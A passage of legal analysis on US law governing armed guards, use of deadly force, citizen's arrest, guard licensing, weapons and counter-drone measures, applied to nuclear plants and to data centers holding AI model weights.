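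The sharpest criticism came from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for stronger reactor security. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, argued that the purpose of the changes was to save reactor owners money by letting them cut security spending. He warned that competing duties could delay police, who also lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. He also noted that the NRC had recently eliminated the security office it set up after the September 11, 2001, attacks.

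Lyman also objected to the new measure of success. Plants must now prevent significant core damage, but the proposal would instead require them to prevent a radiation release above certain doses. According to Lyman, that would allow an accident worse than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. The NRC says in its notice that existing plants would meet the new standard by continuing to prevent core damage, but the proposal would not require them to keep doing so. Lyman did welcome the proposal's stronger protection against the theft of certain reactor fuels.

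The Union of Concerned Scientists is right that the proposal would let owners replace their armed forces with local police, though its statement omits the approval and conditions that the NRC would impose. Those conditions look demanding, but the NRC can bind only the licensee, not a county sheriff, who may send officers to a school shooting when the plant is attacked. Much of the protection that ten guards inside the fence now provide would then depend on estimates of police response times.

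Relying on police instead of guards would also change when deadly force is legal. Police officers have full powers of arrest, and *Garner* lets them use deadly force to stop a suspect who poses a serious danger from escaping, which private guards often may not do. But the Arizona and Kansas statutes apply to armed nuclear security guards and probably not to police officers. An officer could shoot the man with the sledgehammer only if he threatened people seriously enough to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, so in Kansas the officer might have less legal authority to fire than the guard the officer replaced.

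Public comments on the proposal closed on July 27, 2026. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC has finished a different rule, on the use of test data from government reactor projects, and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations under the executive order. This suggests that the security rule was still a proposal at the time of that announcement. Until the NRC issues a final security rule, the minimum of ten armed responders and the training requirement in paragraph (k)(3) remain in force.

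## Force and detention by ordinary private guards in US states

The Arizona and Kansas statutes that widen the powers of nuclear guards apply only at nuclear plants. At a private data center, a guard without a police commission generally has the powers of any private person, plus those the property owner can delegate.

A guard acting as the owner's agent may decide who comes in, search bags if people agreed to searches as a condition of entry or employment, tell visitors to leave, and use moderate force on those who refuse. But an owner cannot delegate a power it lacks. If the owner may not shoot a trespasser, its guards may not either, regardless of their contract or written orders. Someone charged with a killing in Texas can argue that the law authorized it, but outside war the Texas Legislature's *Penal Code* accepts that defense for deadly force only if the person reasonably believed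 that a statute specifically required it, so a requirement in a security company's handbook is not enough.

### Self-defense and defense of others

Most guards who shoot someone rely legally on self-defense or the defense of other people. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) gives a useful statement of the rules. The Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted this draft criminal code in 1962 for states to copy or adapt. The draft is not itself law, but the Institute counted 34 state codes influenced by it.

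Under the Model Penal Code, a person may use force that they believe is immediately necessary to resist unlawful force on the present occasion. They may use deadly force only if they believe it is necessary to prevent death, serious bodily injury, kidnapping or forced sexual intercourse. A person may defend somebody else under the same rules, so a guard needs no special authority to protect a technician.

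Under the Model Penal Code, a guard who honestly believed deadly force was necessary has a defense to murder, but can still face a lesser homicide charge if the belief was reckless or negligent. Texas and Arizona require the belief to be reasonable.

The Model Penal Code requires people to retreat before using deadly force if they can do so in complete safety, but generally not from their place of work unless they started the fight. Texas does not require people to retreat if they are lawfully present, have not provoked the other person and are not committing a crime. Arizona has a similar rule, according to Law of Self Defense's *13-405. Justification; use of deadly physical force*. A guard in either state may therefore stay at the door of a server hall when an attacker comes, but this does not entitle the guard to shoot someone who is trying to slip past and threatens nobody.

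Texas law also presumes that a guard, like anyone else, reasonably believed deadly force was immediately necessary if the guard knew that the other person was forcing their way into the guard's occupied workplace. The presumption supports a claim that the guard feared a deadly attack or a violent crime such as robbery, but trespass alone still does not justify shooting. The presumption does not apply if the guard provoked the intruder or was committing a crime at the time, such as carrying a pistol illegally.

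Even if a Texas guard lawfully fires at an attacker, prosecutors can charge the guard for recklessly injuring or killing a bystander, such as a technician.

### Force to protect property

Moderate force is much easier to justify than deadly force. Section 3.06 of the Model Penal Code allows it when a person believes it is immediately necessary to stop a trespass or to keep someone from carrying off "tangible, movable property". A guard may use such force on the owner's behalf but must first ask the intruder to stop, unless the request would be useless or dangerous, or the property would suffer substantial damage in the meantime. If a thief already has the property, the guard may use force to take it back immediately or in fresh pursuit.

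Section 3.06 rarely allows deadly force to protect property. Except when someone is trying to force a person out of a home, a guard may use it only against someone trying to commit or complete arson, burglary, robbery, or another felonious theft or destruction of property. In addition, either that person must have used or threatened deadly force against the guard or in the guard's presence, or the guard must believe that using lesser force to stop the crime would put someone present in substantial danger of serious bodily injury.

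A guard cannot meet either condition when an unarmed intruder runs for the fence with a drive full of model weights. The second condition applies when lesser force would be too dangerous, but here lesser force would fail because the guard is too slow. The condition would help a guard who is alone at night and would have to wrestle three burglars.

Under section 3.06, a guard may shoot an intruder who has fired a gun, dropped it and run, if the intruder is still completing the theft and the guard shoots to stop it. The intruder has already used deadly force, and the section does not require him to remain dangerous. A Justice Department officer may have to let the same intruder go.

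Many states are stricter. Under FindLaw's *The New Jersey Code of Criminal Justice 2C § 3-6* (2024), defending personal property does not justify deadly force unless another provision, such as self-defense, does. Similarly, under Counsel Stack's *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 18-1-706* (2026), a person may use reasonable physical force against a thief but may use deadly force only to defend a person. Hawaii's version of section 3.06 generally prohibits deadly force, with exceptions for dangerous thieves. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-306* explains that self-defense already covers these exceptions, but the drafters listed them separately because of the general prohibition.

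### Katko v. Briney and automatic weapons

The best-known American case on the subject is the Iowa Supreme Court's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). The Brineys stored old furniture in an unoccupied farmhouse. After several thefts, Mr. Briney set up a gun to fire automatically at intruders and, at his wife's suggestion, aimed it at leg height. Katko broke in, and the gun seriously wounded his leg. He pleaded guilty to petty larceny and paid a $50 fine, then sued the Brineys. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensatory damages and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award.

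According to LexPlug's *Katko v. Briney Case Brief*, the court held that owners may not protect property with force likely to kill or seriously injure a trespasser, unless the intrusion threatens the occupants with death or serious harm. The exception did not apply because the Brineys' house was unoccupied. This was a civil case, so the court decided only what the couple owed, but the Iowa Code's *708.9 Spring guns and traps* (2017) also makes it a crime to set a spring gun that can cause serious injury.

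The ruling matters more for machines than for guards. Unlike the Brineys' gun, a guard can tell a burglar from a lost electrician or a firefighter, and can stop when the person surrenders. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) examines what the case implies for security robots. Under the Model Penal Code, an owner may use a device to protect property only if it is not designed to cause death or serious injury and the owner does not know that it creates a substantial risk of either. Using the device must also be reasonable in the circumstances, and either the device must be customary or intruders must be adequately warned about it. A vestibule that locks a thief between two doors could pass this test, but a rifle connected to a motion sensor could not.

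### Citizen's arrest and the risk of being wrong

An ordinary guard who holds an intruder for the police usually relies on the state's citizen's arrest law. The Arizona Legislature's *Arrest by private person* (section 13-3884) allows anyone to arrest a person who commits a felony, or a misdemeanor amounting to a breach of the peace, in the arrester's presence. A private person may also arrest someone for a felony they did not witness, but only if someone has "in fact" committed it and there is reasonable ground to believe the suspect did.

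Because a felony must "in fact" have been committed, the guard bears much of the risk of a mistake. Suppose a guard in Phoenix sees a contractor carry a drive labeled as model weights out of a loading dock at midnight, and detains him. If the contractor was stealing the drive, the arrest is lawful. If a manager had asked him to take it to another building, there was no felony and the guard had no power of arrest, however suspicious it looked. The contractor could sue for false imprisonment.

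The guard has a better defense to a criminal charge for grabbing the contractor. The Arizona Legislature's *Justification; use of physical force in law enforcement* (section 13-409) justifies force if a reasonable person would have believed that the arrest was lawful and that force was immediately necessary to make it. The guard must also make the purpose of the arrest known if possible. A guard who meets these conditions can be innocent of assault even if the arrest was invalid.

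Under the same statute, a guard may lack power to hold a quiet trespasser for the police. Trespass in a fenced commercial yard is ordinarily a misdemeanor, and someone who wanders around silently may not be breaching the peace. The guard can order that person out and use moderate force if the person refuses. The guard can detain the person if there is evidence of a plan to steal, because entering the yard to commit a theft is burglary, a felony.

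### Shooting a suspect who runs

The common law allowed a private person to kill a fleeing felon in some circumstances if there was no other way to stop the escape. But under section 3.07 of the Model Penal Code, only a peace officer, or someone helping a person they believe to be one, may use deadly force to make an arrest. The arrest must be for a felony, and the force must create no substantial risk to innocent people. Either the felony must have involved deadly force or the threat of it, or there must be a substantial risk that the suspect will kill or seriously injure someone if the arrest is delayed.

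Arizona has not followed this rule. The Arizona Legislature's *Justification; use of deadly physical force in law enforcement* (section 13-410) lets a person making a lawful arrest threaten deadly force against a felon who is fleeing from justice. A private person may use deadly force only if the suspect resists "the discharge of a legal duty" with physical force or while apparently able to use deadly force. A guard may therefore shout and point a pistol at the unarmed intruder running with the drive, but may not fire if the intruder keeps running.

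Read literally, Arizona's rule would let a guard shoot a suspect who merely throws punches during an arrest. The state's standard jury instruction, reproduced in Law of Self Defense's *Arizona Jury Instructions*, repeats the statute's wording, so it does not remove the problem. There are two arguments against this result. The force must still be immediately necessary to make the arrest, which is hard to show if two colleagues are nearby. A private guard also has the power to arrest but usually no legal duty to, and a prosecutor could argue that a duty in an employment contract does not count as a legal duty.

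### Georgia's repeal

In February 2020 three white men chased Ahmaud Arbery, an unarmed Black man, through a neighborhood near Brunswick, Georgia, and one of them shot him dead. A local prosecutor cited the state's Civil War-era citizen's arrest law as a reason not to charge them, but a jury later convicted all three of murder. Governor Brian Kemp signed the law's repeal on May 10, 2021, according to the Moultrie Observer's *A year after Ahmaud Arbery's death, citizen's arrest repealed* (2021).

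The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 479* (2021) repealed the article on arrest by private persons and a separate section that let licensed security guards make arrests. It replaced them with a limited power to detain. Licensed guards may detain someone when their work requires it. Shops, restaurants and other businesses may detain a person they have reasonable grounds to believe committed or attempted certain thefts. The law does not require proof that a theft occurred, so in this respect a Georgia guard bears less risk than one in Arizona.

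The provision for other businesses covers any company that owns goods on its own premises or on someone else's premises where it does business. If an AI company keeps its servers in a rented part of another firm's data center, its own employees could therefore detain a suspected thief there.

Anyone who detains a person in Georgia must release that person or call the police within a reasonable time. When handing the person over, they must include any belongings they took. A guard may use reasonable force, but may use deadly force only to defend people or a home or to prevent a forcible felony. A forcible felony is one that involves force or the threat of force against a person, so the unarmed theft of a drive does not qualify.

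The Georgia bill bars suits for false arrest or false imprisonment over reasonable detentions by shops and restaurants, and by people acting under the state's general law on justified force. It does not clearly extend that protection to a data center's guards who rely only on the new power to detain. *HB 479* (Beato and Davies, 2022) describes the act as clarifying detention powers for shops, restaurants and other businesses.

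Georgia was the first state to repeal and reform its citizen's arrest statute, according to the Georgia Governor's Office. Lawmakers elsewhere proposed similar repeals after Ahmaud Arbery's death, but Arizona, Texas and Virginia still allow private arrests. The Texas Legislature has since changed its law on force in arrests without giving private guards any new power. Provisions from 2021, later amended, let only law enforcement agencies use the state's arrest rules to justify force by drone. A June 2025 provision on stun guns and other less-lethal weapons covers police and prison guards.

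### Deadly force against theft in Texas

Texas, which has many data centers, is the main exception to the rule against using deadly force to protect property. Sections 9.41 to 9.44 of its Penal Code set out the exception.

Section 9.41 allows a person in lawful possession of land or "tangible, movable property" to use ordinary force when he or she reasonably believes it is immediately necessary to stop a trespass or unlawful interference with the property. Someone who has already lost the property may use force to recover it, immediately or in fresh pursuit, only if he or she reasonably believes that the taker had no claim of right to it, or if the taker used force, threats or fraud.

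Section 9.42 allows deadly force if three conditions are met:

1. Section 9.41 would allow the person to use ordinary force.
2. The person reasonably believes that deadly force is immediately necessary for one of two purposes. The first is to prevent the imminent commission of arson, burglary, robbery or aggravated robbery, or of theft or criminal mischief during the nighttime. The second is to keep someone from escaping with the property while fleeing immediately after burglary, robbery, aggravated robbery or theft during the nighttime.
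3. The person reasonably believes either that the property cannot be protected or recovered by any other means, or that lesser force would expose somebody to a substantial risk of death or serious bodily injury.

The law does not require the thief to be armed or the property to have a minimum value. Burglary and robbery count at any hour, although people often describe the law as a rule about theft at night. In Texas, burglary includes entering a closed building without consent in order to steal, so the law applies to a thief who breaks into a server hall at noon. The chapter does not define "nighttime", which could matter for a theft from an open loading dock at dusk.

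Section 9.42's list of offenses for fleeing suspects leaves out arson and criminal mischief. A guard may be able to shoot a saboteur who is about to smash a row of servers at night, but the section does not authorize the guard to shoot him as he runs away empty-handed.

A guard normally protects somebody else's property, which section 9.43 covers. The guard must reasonably believe that the circumstances would justify the same force if the property were the guard's own. The guard must also reasonably believe that the interference is theft of movable property or criminal mischief to it, that the owner asked for protection, or that the guard has a legal duty to protect the property. Close family ties to the owner also satisfy this second requirement, which a guard on contract should easily meet.

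A neighbor with no guard contract can also meet the Texas test for using deadly force to protect someone else's property. In November 2007 Joe Horn, of Pasadena, Texas, saw two men burgling the house next door in daylight, went outside with a shotgun and killed both. He said he had feared for his life. In 2008 a grand jury declined to indict him. Grand juries do not explain their decisions, so it is unclear whether the jurors relied on the property rules or on self-defense.

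Section 9.44 of the Texas code applies the rules on ordinary force to protective devices by extending sections 9.41 and 9.43 to them. Installing the device must be reasonable, the device must not be designed to kill or seriously injure, and the installer must not know that it creates a substantial risk of doing so. Section 9.44 does not extend section 9.42, which lets a guard shoot some thieves, so an owner may not build a device to do the same.

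The Fourth Amendment limits when police may shoot a fleeing burglar, but it ordinarily does not bind private guards. A Texas guard could therefore lawfully shoot a fleeing, unarmed thief in a situation where a police officer could not.

### Whether model weights count as property in Texas

A storage device is tangible and movable, so section 9.42 can apply if the intruder takes the company's own drive at night, whether it holds model weights or other data.

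The third condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the company fears losing control of the weights, while section 9.42 is about protecting or recovering tangible property. If cameras had identified the thief, police might well recover the drive a day later, after the thief had copied everything on it. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the drive was recoverable by other means. The guard could reply that nobody could reasonably expect to see the drive again once a masked stranger had crossed the fence. On a dark night with no police nearby, a jury might well accept the guard's argument.

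If the intruder copies the weights onto his own drive, the company still has all its tangible property. Texas's general definition of theft can include intangible property, and stealing trade secrets is a separate offense, but sections 9.41 and 9.42 protect only land and "tangible, movable property". A guard who shot the intruder as he fled would probably have no defense under those sections, though the guard might have one if the drive belonged to the company.

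For the same reason, a file copied over a network does not count. The company has lost no tangible object, and the thief may be on another continent. Even if an employee is sending the file from inside the building, the guard's best argument under section 9.42 would be that the employee is tampering with the company's servers, which can be criminal mischief. That argument is weak, and it would fail if the guard could have stopped the transfer by pulling out the network cable.

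Texas also has a general defense of necessity. A guard could rely on it only if the shot was immediately necessary to avoid "imminent" harm, the harm avoided clearly outweighed the harm done, and the legislature had not plainly meant to exclude the defense. Deaths that a stolen model might help cause next year would probably not count as imminent. A court might also conclude that the legislature meant its detailed rules on protecting property to be complete, and so to exclude the necessity defense.

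Section 3.07 of the Model Penal Code offers a better argument. Its provision on preventing crime is not limited to peace officers, and it permits deadly force when the person using it believes there is a substantial risk that the criminal will cause death or serious injury to someone unless the crime is prevented. The shot must be immediately necessary, but the deaths need not be imminent. The provision seems to apply if a guard knows that the thief intends to use a model to build a weapon. The argument is much weaker against a thief who wants to sell the weights, because the thief himself must pose the risk. The provision is also subject to section 3.06's limits on protecting property, so the guard would have to persuade the court that the shot was meant to protect people. It gives a guard a defense only in states that enacted something like it.

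### Virginia, Arizona and Georgia

Virginia, which has the country's largest concentration of data centers, gives some guards a clearer power of arrest than Arizona does but much less freedom to use a gun. The Code of Virginia's *§ 9.1-146. Limitation on powers of registered armed security officers* lets a registered armed officer of a private security business arrest someone for an offense committed in the officer's presence on premises the business is contracted to protect, including misdemeanors such as peaceful trespass. The officer counts as an arresting officer under the state's law on summonses.

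The power has gaps that matter to a data center. It belongs to security firms' officers at locations they are under contract to protect, so it would not naturally cover guards the data center employs directly. It covers officers only while they are at the protected location, so an officer who chased someone down the public road would have to rely on common law. Unarmed contract guards have no such power, according to a 1989 study in the Virginia Legislative Information System, even though their training was nearly the same. Sands Anderson's *Citizen's Arrest in Virginia* (2021), a law firm's note, points out that far fewer cases there analyze citizen's arrest than police arrest, which makes the common law risky to rely on.

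LegiScan's *VA HB2369* (2015), a Virginia bill, defines an armed security officer to include someone employed to deter theft of "tangible or intangible" personal property, which would cover guards who protect information. This definition does not expand the right to use force. In *Commonwealth v. Alexander* (2000), a man had pointed a rifle at someone who came to repossess a vehicle, and the state's Supreme Court held that a person may not even brandish a deadly weapon solely to protect personal property. A Virginia guard may tackle an unarmed thief but should not draw a pistol just to stop the theft.

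Arizona's general rule on protecting movable property is close to New Jersey's and Colorado's. Justia's *§13-408 Justification; use of physical force in defense of property* (2005) allows a person to use physical force to prevent theft, but allows deadly force only under the state's rules on defending people or preventing crime. A 2026 copy of the *Arizona Revised Statutes* has the same wording.

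Arizona's rule on crime prevention is more permissive. The Arizona Legislature's *Justification; use of force in crime prevention; applicability* (section 13-411) permits deadly force that a person reasonably believes is immediately necessary to prevent listed crimes, including first-degree and second-degree burglary and armed robbery. It applies at a place of business, imposes no duty to retreat, and presumes that people act reasonably when they act to prevent what they reasonably believe is one of these crimes. As at the state's nuclear plants, the list omits the third-degree burglary that an unarmed thief commits. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Burglary in the first degree; classification*, a thief who knowingly has a deadly weapon commits first-degree burglary, which is on the list, even if he never draws the weapon.

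The Arizona Legislature's *Justification; use of physical force in defense of premises* (section 13-407) also lets an owner's agent threaten deadly force to end a criminal trespass, but the agent may use it only to defend people. The section defines premises as real property and structures adapted for "both human residence and lodging". It is unclear whether that phrase excludes the inside of a server building, so a guard there would do better to rely on the arrest rule, which has no such limit.

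The table shows whether a guard may shoot an intruder who is taking the company's own drive at night, if lesser force would not stop him.

| | Unarmed and running with the drive | Fired, dropped the gun, running with the drive | Armed and inside, has threatened nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | No | Probably | Only if lesser force would be seriously dangerous |
| Virginia | No | Doubtful | Only if the guard reasonably fears imminent death or serious injury |
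| Texas | Yes, if the drive cannot be saved or recovered in any other way | Probably | Probably |
| Arizona | No, but may threaten to | Doubtful | Probably |
| Georgia | No | Probably not | Only to protect a person or prevent a violent felony |

The middle column is uncertain for Arizona and Georgia because their rules refer to preventing a crime, so the guard would have to argue that an armed burglary or robbery was still in progress while the intruder ran. Texas's rules expressly refer to escape.

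### Murder charges and damages

The guard who killed Freddy Nelson at the Portland shopping center in 2021 was enforcing an owner's wish to keep Nelson off the property. He pepper-sprayed Nelson in his truck, then stood in front of the truck and shot him through the windshield. He claimed he feared Nelson would run him over. In 2023 a jury convicted him of second-degree murder, and the court sentenced him to life in prison. Nelson's widow won a $21.25 million civil verdict the following year.

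In the Walgreens shooting in San Francisco, by contrast, the prosecutor brought no charges. The outcomes differed partly because of how the danger arose. At Walgreens, the guard had let Banko Brown up and stepped back before Brown lunged. In Portland, the guard's conduct had turned an argument about trespassing into a confrontation with a moving vehicle. State law often limits self-defense for people who create the danger. In Texas, someone who provoked the other person's force generally loses the right to self-defense unless they abandon the encounter, or clearly try to, and the other person keeps attacking. An owner that orders guards to confront every trespasser makes this kind of killing more likely.

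If a guard shot someone to keep a company's drive from leaving the site, the victim's family could more easily show that the guard was acting in the course of the job than if the shooting had come from a private quarrel. A rule against shooting thieves would help the company show that it had trained its guards properly, but would not necessarily free it from liability for what the guard did.

Texas gives guards unusual protection from damages. Its Penal Code leaves civil remedies intact even when force is justified, but section 83.001 of its Civil Practice and Remedies Code makes a defendant who used justified force immune from civil liability for the resulting injury or death. Because the section refers to a defendant "who uses force", it less clearly protects a company accused of careless hiring or training. The family of someone killed could also try to defeat the guard's immunity by persuading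 a civil jury that the force was unjustified.

The company can also face criminal charges. Under section 2.07 of the Model Penal Code, a corporation may be convicted of an offense that its board or a senior manager authorized, commanded or recklessly tolerated within the scope of their work. Managers are personally accountable for crimes they cause in the company's name. In a state that forbids killing to protect property, an executive who ordered guards to shoot anyone leaving with model weights could therefore expose himself and the company to a homicide charge if a guard killed someone on that order.

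## Licenses, weapons and drone defense for ordinary private guards

State law decides who may work as an armed guard at a data center and when that guard may shoot. A security firm normally needs a license to supply guards, and each armed guard needs a personal registration or permit, which requires training. The requirements vary most for guards who work directly for the company they protect.

### Putting an armed guard on post

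| State | Law and agency | Training for an armed guard | Armed guards employed in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Code title 9.1; Department of Criminal Justice Services | About 50 hours, roughly half of them on the handgun | Must register only if they deal with the general public |
| Texas | Occupations Code chapter 1702; Department of Public Safety | 45 hours | Each guard needs a commission, and the employer must register its security department |
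| Arizona | Revised Statutes title 32, chapter 26; Department of Public Safety | 8 hours of basic training and 16 hours on firearms | Appear to fall outside the licensing law |
| California | Business and Professions Code; Bureau of Security and Investigative Services | 40 hours of guard training and 14 hours for the firearm permit | Lose the in-house exemption if they carry a gun |
| New York | General Business Law article 7-A; Department of State | 8 hours before starting, 16 on the job and 47 on firearms | Covered in the same way as contract guards |

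Virginia's exemption suits a data center well. It covers regular employees of a company outside the security business whose main duty is to protect their employer's property. Those who carry a gun must register only if they are in direct contact with the general public, which the law defines as people with access to areas open to all. Almost nobody enters a data center without an appointment, so an owner could argue that its own guards inside the fence need not register. But those guards would lack the arrest power that Virginia gives to security firms' registered officers.

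In Texas, an in-house guard who never carries a gun is often exempt from licensing, but an armed one needs the same commission as a contract guard. A commissioned officer on duty must ordinarily wear a distinctive uniform and carry the gun in plain view, so an owner could not hide an armed response team among its technicians without an additional license for plainclothes bodyguards.

In California, an AI company that wants armed guards will usually hire a licensed security firm. In New York, a guard also needs a pistol license from a local official.

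In these hours, a guard learns the law, basic safety and marksmanship, mostly with a pistol. The courses do not prepare five people to enter a server hall together against an armed intruder, as a response force may have to. A state will license a guard who has never trained for that, so the owner has to decide what further training to require. If a shooting leads to a lawsuit, the family's lawyers will probably argue that the state minimum was not enough for the work the owner assigned.

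### What a response team may carry

Texas and Arizona generally let a company buy semiautomatic rifles and standard 30-round magazines for its guards if the guards can legally possess guns and hold the permits their posts require. California and New York ban many of the rifles a response force would choose and limit magazines to ten rounds, with no general exception for private guards. The NRC's power to override such bans does not cover ordinary data centers.

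Virginia falls between these two pairs. A long-standing state law restricts carrying certain loaded semiautomatic weapons on public streets in listed places, including Loudoun and Prince William counties, which hold much of the state's data center industry. The law exempts licensed security guards. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed broader bans on the sale of assault weapons that the General Assembly passed in 2024 and 2025. He left office in January 2026, so an owner there should check the rules again before buying rifles.

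Body armor raises few legal difficulties. Federal law bars people convicted of violent felonies from having it, and most states let other adults buy it. But New York limits purchases to people in state-approved professions, so an owner there would need to confirm that its guards qualify.

A rifle fired in a corridor can damage hearing, and a suppressor reduces the noise. Virginia, Texas and Arizona allow suppressors, while California and New York do not. Federal law requires the same registration and transfer approval for suppressors as for short-barreled rifles, although Congress cut the transfer tax on suppressors to zero from January 2026.

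A 1986 federal ban normally prevents a private company from giving its guards machine guns. Machine guns registered before the ban can still be transferred with ATF's approval where state law allows, but they are scarce and very expensive, and the newest are 40 years old. A response team at a private data center would therefore carry semiautomatic rifles at best. In California or New York, it would have fewer rifles to choose from and be limited to small magazines.

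### Armed guards at data centers now

There is little public evidence about armed guards at data centers. Switch, a data center company based in Las Vegas, has advertised armed guards for years, and security firms recruit armed officers for data center posts. These advertisements show that some sites have armed guards, but they seldom include details about the guards' weapons or any training to fight as a team, which companies have good reasons to keep private.

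Owners are buying more security. An executive at Salute, which serves data center operators and supplies some with guards, told Bloomberg Government of "an incredible uptick" in inquiries in the spring of 2026. The measures described were fences, cameras, biometric checkpoints and robot dogs, with no mention of armed guards. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, more than half of respondents named human threats, from inside or outside, as the biggest security risk. Some former officials and industry insiders think data centers should move closer to the security of nuclear plants. State law would let an owner go some way in that direction with guards on the ground, but it gives the owner almost no authority to defend against an attack from the air.

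### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

At the start of March 2026, during a war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones "directly struck" two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, according to the company's cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS said a nearby strike also damaged a third in Bahrain (Bloomberg Government, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). It reported structural damage and interrupted power (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). All three sites went offline, disrupting banking and payments, according to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), which attributes the strikes to Iranian drones or missiles.

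AWS expected a prolonged recovery. Its Bahrain service was disrupted again after further drone attacks later that month, Arab News reported in *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). The company did not say which site was affected or whether it was damaged.

These were attacks by a state's armed forces during a war, and no private guard force in the United States prepares for such attacks. The more immediate domestic worry is a cheap commercial drone. Larry Fink is the chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock, whose AI consortium agreed in 2025 to buy a data center company. In May he asked whether a domestic terrorist might attack with "a $3,000 drone". A small drone could also photograph guard posts or carry tools to a roof. Guards who saw one would have few lawful ways to stop it.

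### Why an owner may not shoot down or jam a drone

Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, even when it hovers a few feet above private land. Destroying an aircraft is a federal crime under 18 U.S.C. 32, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The law has no exception for landowners whose property the drone is crossing. A guard who shot at a drone that was about to drop a bomb on people could at least argue self-defense or defense of others. That argument would not help a guard who brought down a camera drone to protect company secrets.

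Electronic drone defenses may violate other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists several that have limited even the police. Hacking into a drone to control it may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and sending false signals to mislead its navigation may violate a law against interfering with satellites. Intercepting the radio link to find the operator may violate the Wiretap Act.

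Jamming the drone's radio link also violates section 333 of the Communications Act, which forbids willful interference with licensed or authorized radio communications. A jammer at a data center could also disrupt phones, GPS and aircraft equipment outside the fence, so the government has reasons for the ban unrelated to the drone.

An owner may still use cameras, infrared sensors, microphones and radar to detect drones. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* (2026), the federal rules on police counter-drone work do not cover these methods, and contractors may provide them, though a radar may need a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Guards can also move people indoors, call the police and look for the operator on the ground. Whether they may detain the operator depends on the state's ordinary rules on arrest and detention.

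### What the police may now do

Only a few federal agencies could lawfully disable drones until the SAFER SKIES Act, signed on December 18, 2025, extended the power to state and local police and prison agencies. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security issued rules for these agencies on July 1, 2026. An officer can qualify to detect drones through an online course, but must complete a two-week residential course to disable them. By July 1, the FBI's training center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most American data centers are therefore probably far from a qualified officer.

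A data center near one could still get some protection. A police agency may protect critical infrastructure, people, facilities or assets, and its own senior official decides whether a site qualifies. The Congressional Research Service explains that critical infrastructure sites may have a standing operations plan for up to 365 days, so the police would not have to write a new one for each flight. Before disabling a drone, an officer must conclude that it poses a current, credible threat, and must use the least disruptive method that will work. One sign of a credible threat is the drone's use to gain access to lawfully protected information, which could apply to an attempt to steal model weights.

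The owner's guards cannot use this power, because the Code of Federal Regulations limits it to officers and employees of the agency. The rules forbid contractors to operate equipment that disables drones or to judge whether a threat is credible. They also prohibit a qualified police agency from acting as the nominal sponsor of a system that a private company runs. A data center could give the police space and information, but an officer would have to operate the equipment.

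Even the legal basis for police jamming is disputed. SAFER SKIES sets aside the laws on aircraft, hacking and wiretapping but does not mention section 333. In July the FCC's staff ruled that police who follow the federal rules may share the federal government's immunity from that section, and granted them use of the airwaves for 180 days, until about the end of 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes the challenge that CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, filed in August. CTIA argues that the FCC cannot grant an exemption that Congress chose not to include, and that this kind of immunity protects only those acting as agents of the federal government. The second argument seems strong because, according to CTIA, the rules describe police agencies as acting independently. The ruling would also protect a private party working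 for a federal agency that has counter-drone authority, but not a company defending its own building.

### The Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced S. 4380 on April 22, 2026, to give private owners a similar power. The bill went to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Representative Matt Van Epps of Tennessee introduced the House version, H.R. 9232, on June 9, and it went to the committees on transportation, the judiciary and homeland security. Neither bill appears to have advanced since then.

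The Senate text of the U.S. Congress' *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026) would let the owner of a covered facility, and the owner's security staff and contractors, act against a drone that posed a credible threat to the facility. Police agencies, by contrast, may not use contractors for this work. Everyone who used the power would need federal training and certification, could use only types of equipment on the government's approved list, and would have to coordinate with the Federal Aviation Administration. The bill would authorize $250 million in equipment grants over fiscal years 2027 to 2031. The owners' authority would end on September 30, 2031, three months before the expiry date the FCC (2026) gives for the police authority.

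The Secretary of Homeland Security would designate the high-risk facilities covered, after consulting the Secretary of Energy, and the list would have to include nuclear plants and key parts of the electric grid. *Cotton Introduces Bill to Protect Critical Infrastructure from Drones* (2026), from Sen. Tom Cotton's office, gives hospitals, power plants and water treatment works as examples. The bill does not name data centers, but Cotton later told the Daily Caller News Foundation that large AI data centers could qualify because of their energy use and their economic or security importance (*New Republican Legislation Could Be Arming BlackRock-Owned Data Centers*). That is a plausible reading of the bill, but the Secretary would decide whether each site qualified.

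The bill sets aside the same laws on aircraft, hacking and wiretapping as SAFER SKIES, and it also fails to mention section 333. An owner who jammed a drone could point to a separate section that bars civil and criminal claims over authorized actions, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct. The FCC might answer that Congress had never authorized the interference. The bill also doesn't set aside any gun laws. Van Epps said that approved technologies could include "projectile-based systems", but if such a system were a machine gun, the 1986 ban would still apply to a private owner.

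If a certified guard carelessly brought a drone down on a passing driver, the bill's liability section would bar the driver from suing the guard or the owner unless the carelessness amounted to gross negligence. The bill deems the act a federal one "for purposes of liability protection" but does not state whether the driver could sue the government instead.

Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected that the bill would give companies with little public accountability a sovereign power over national airspace. She also warned about systems that identify and disable drones without a human decision. The bill's requirements for training and approved equipment partly address the first objection, but its text does not require a person to decide whether to fire or jam.

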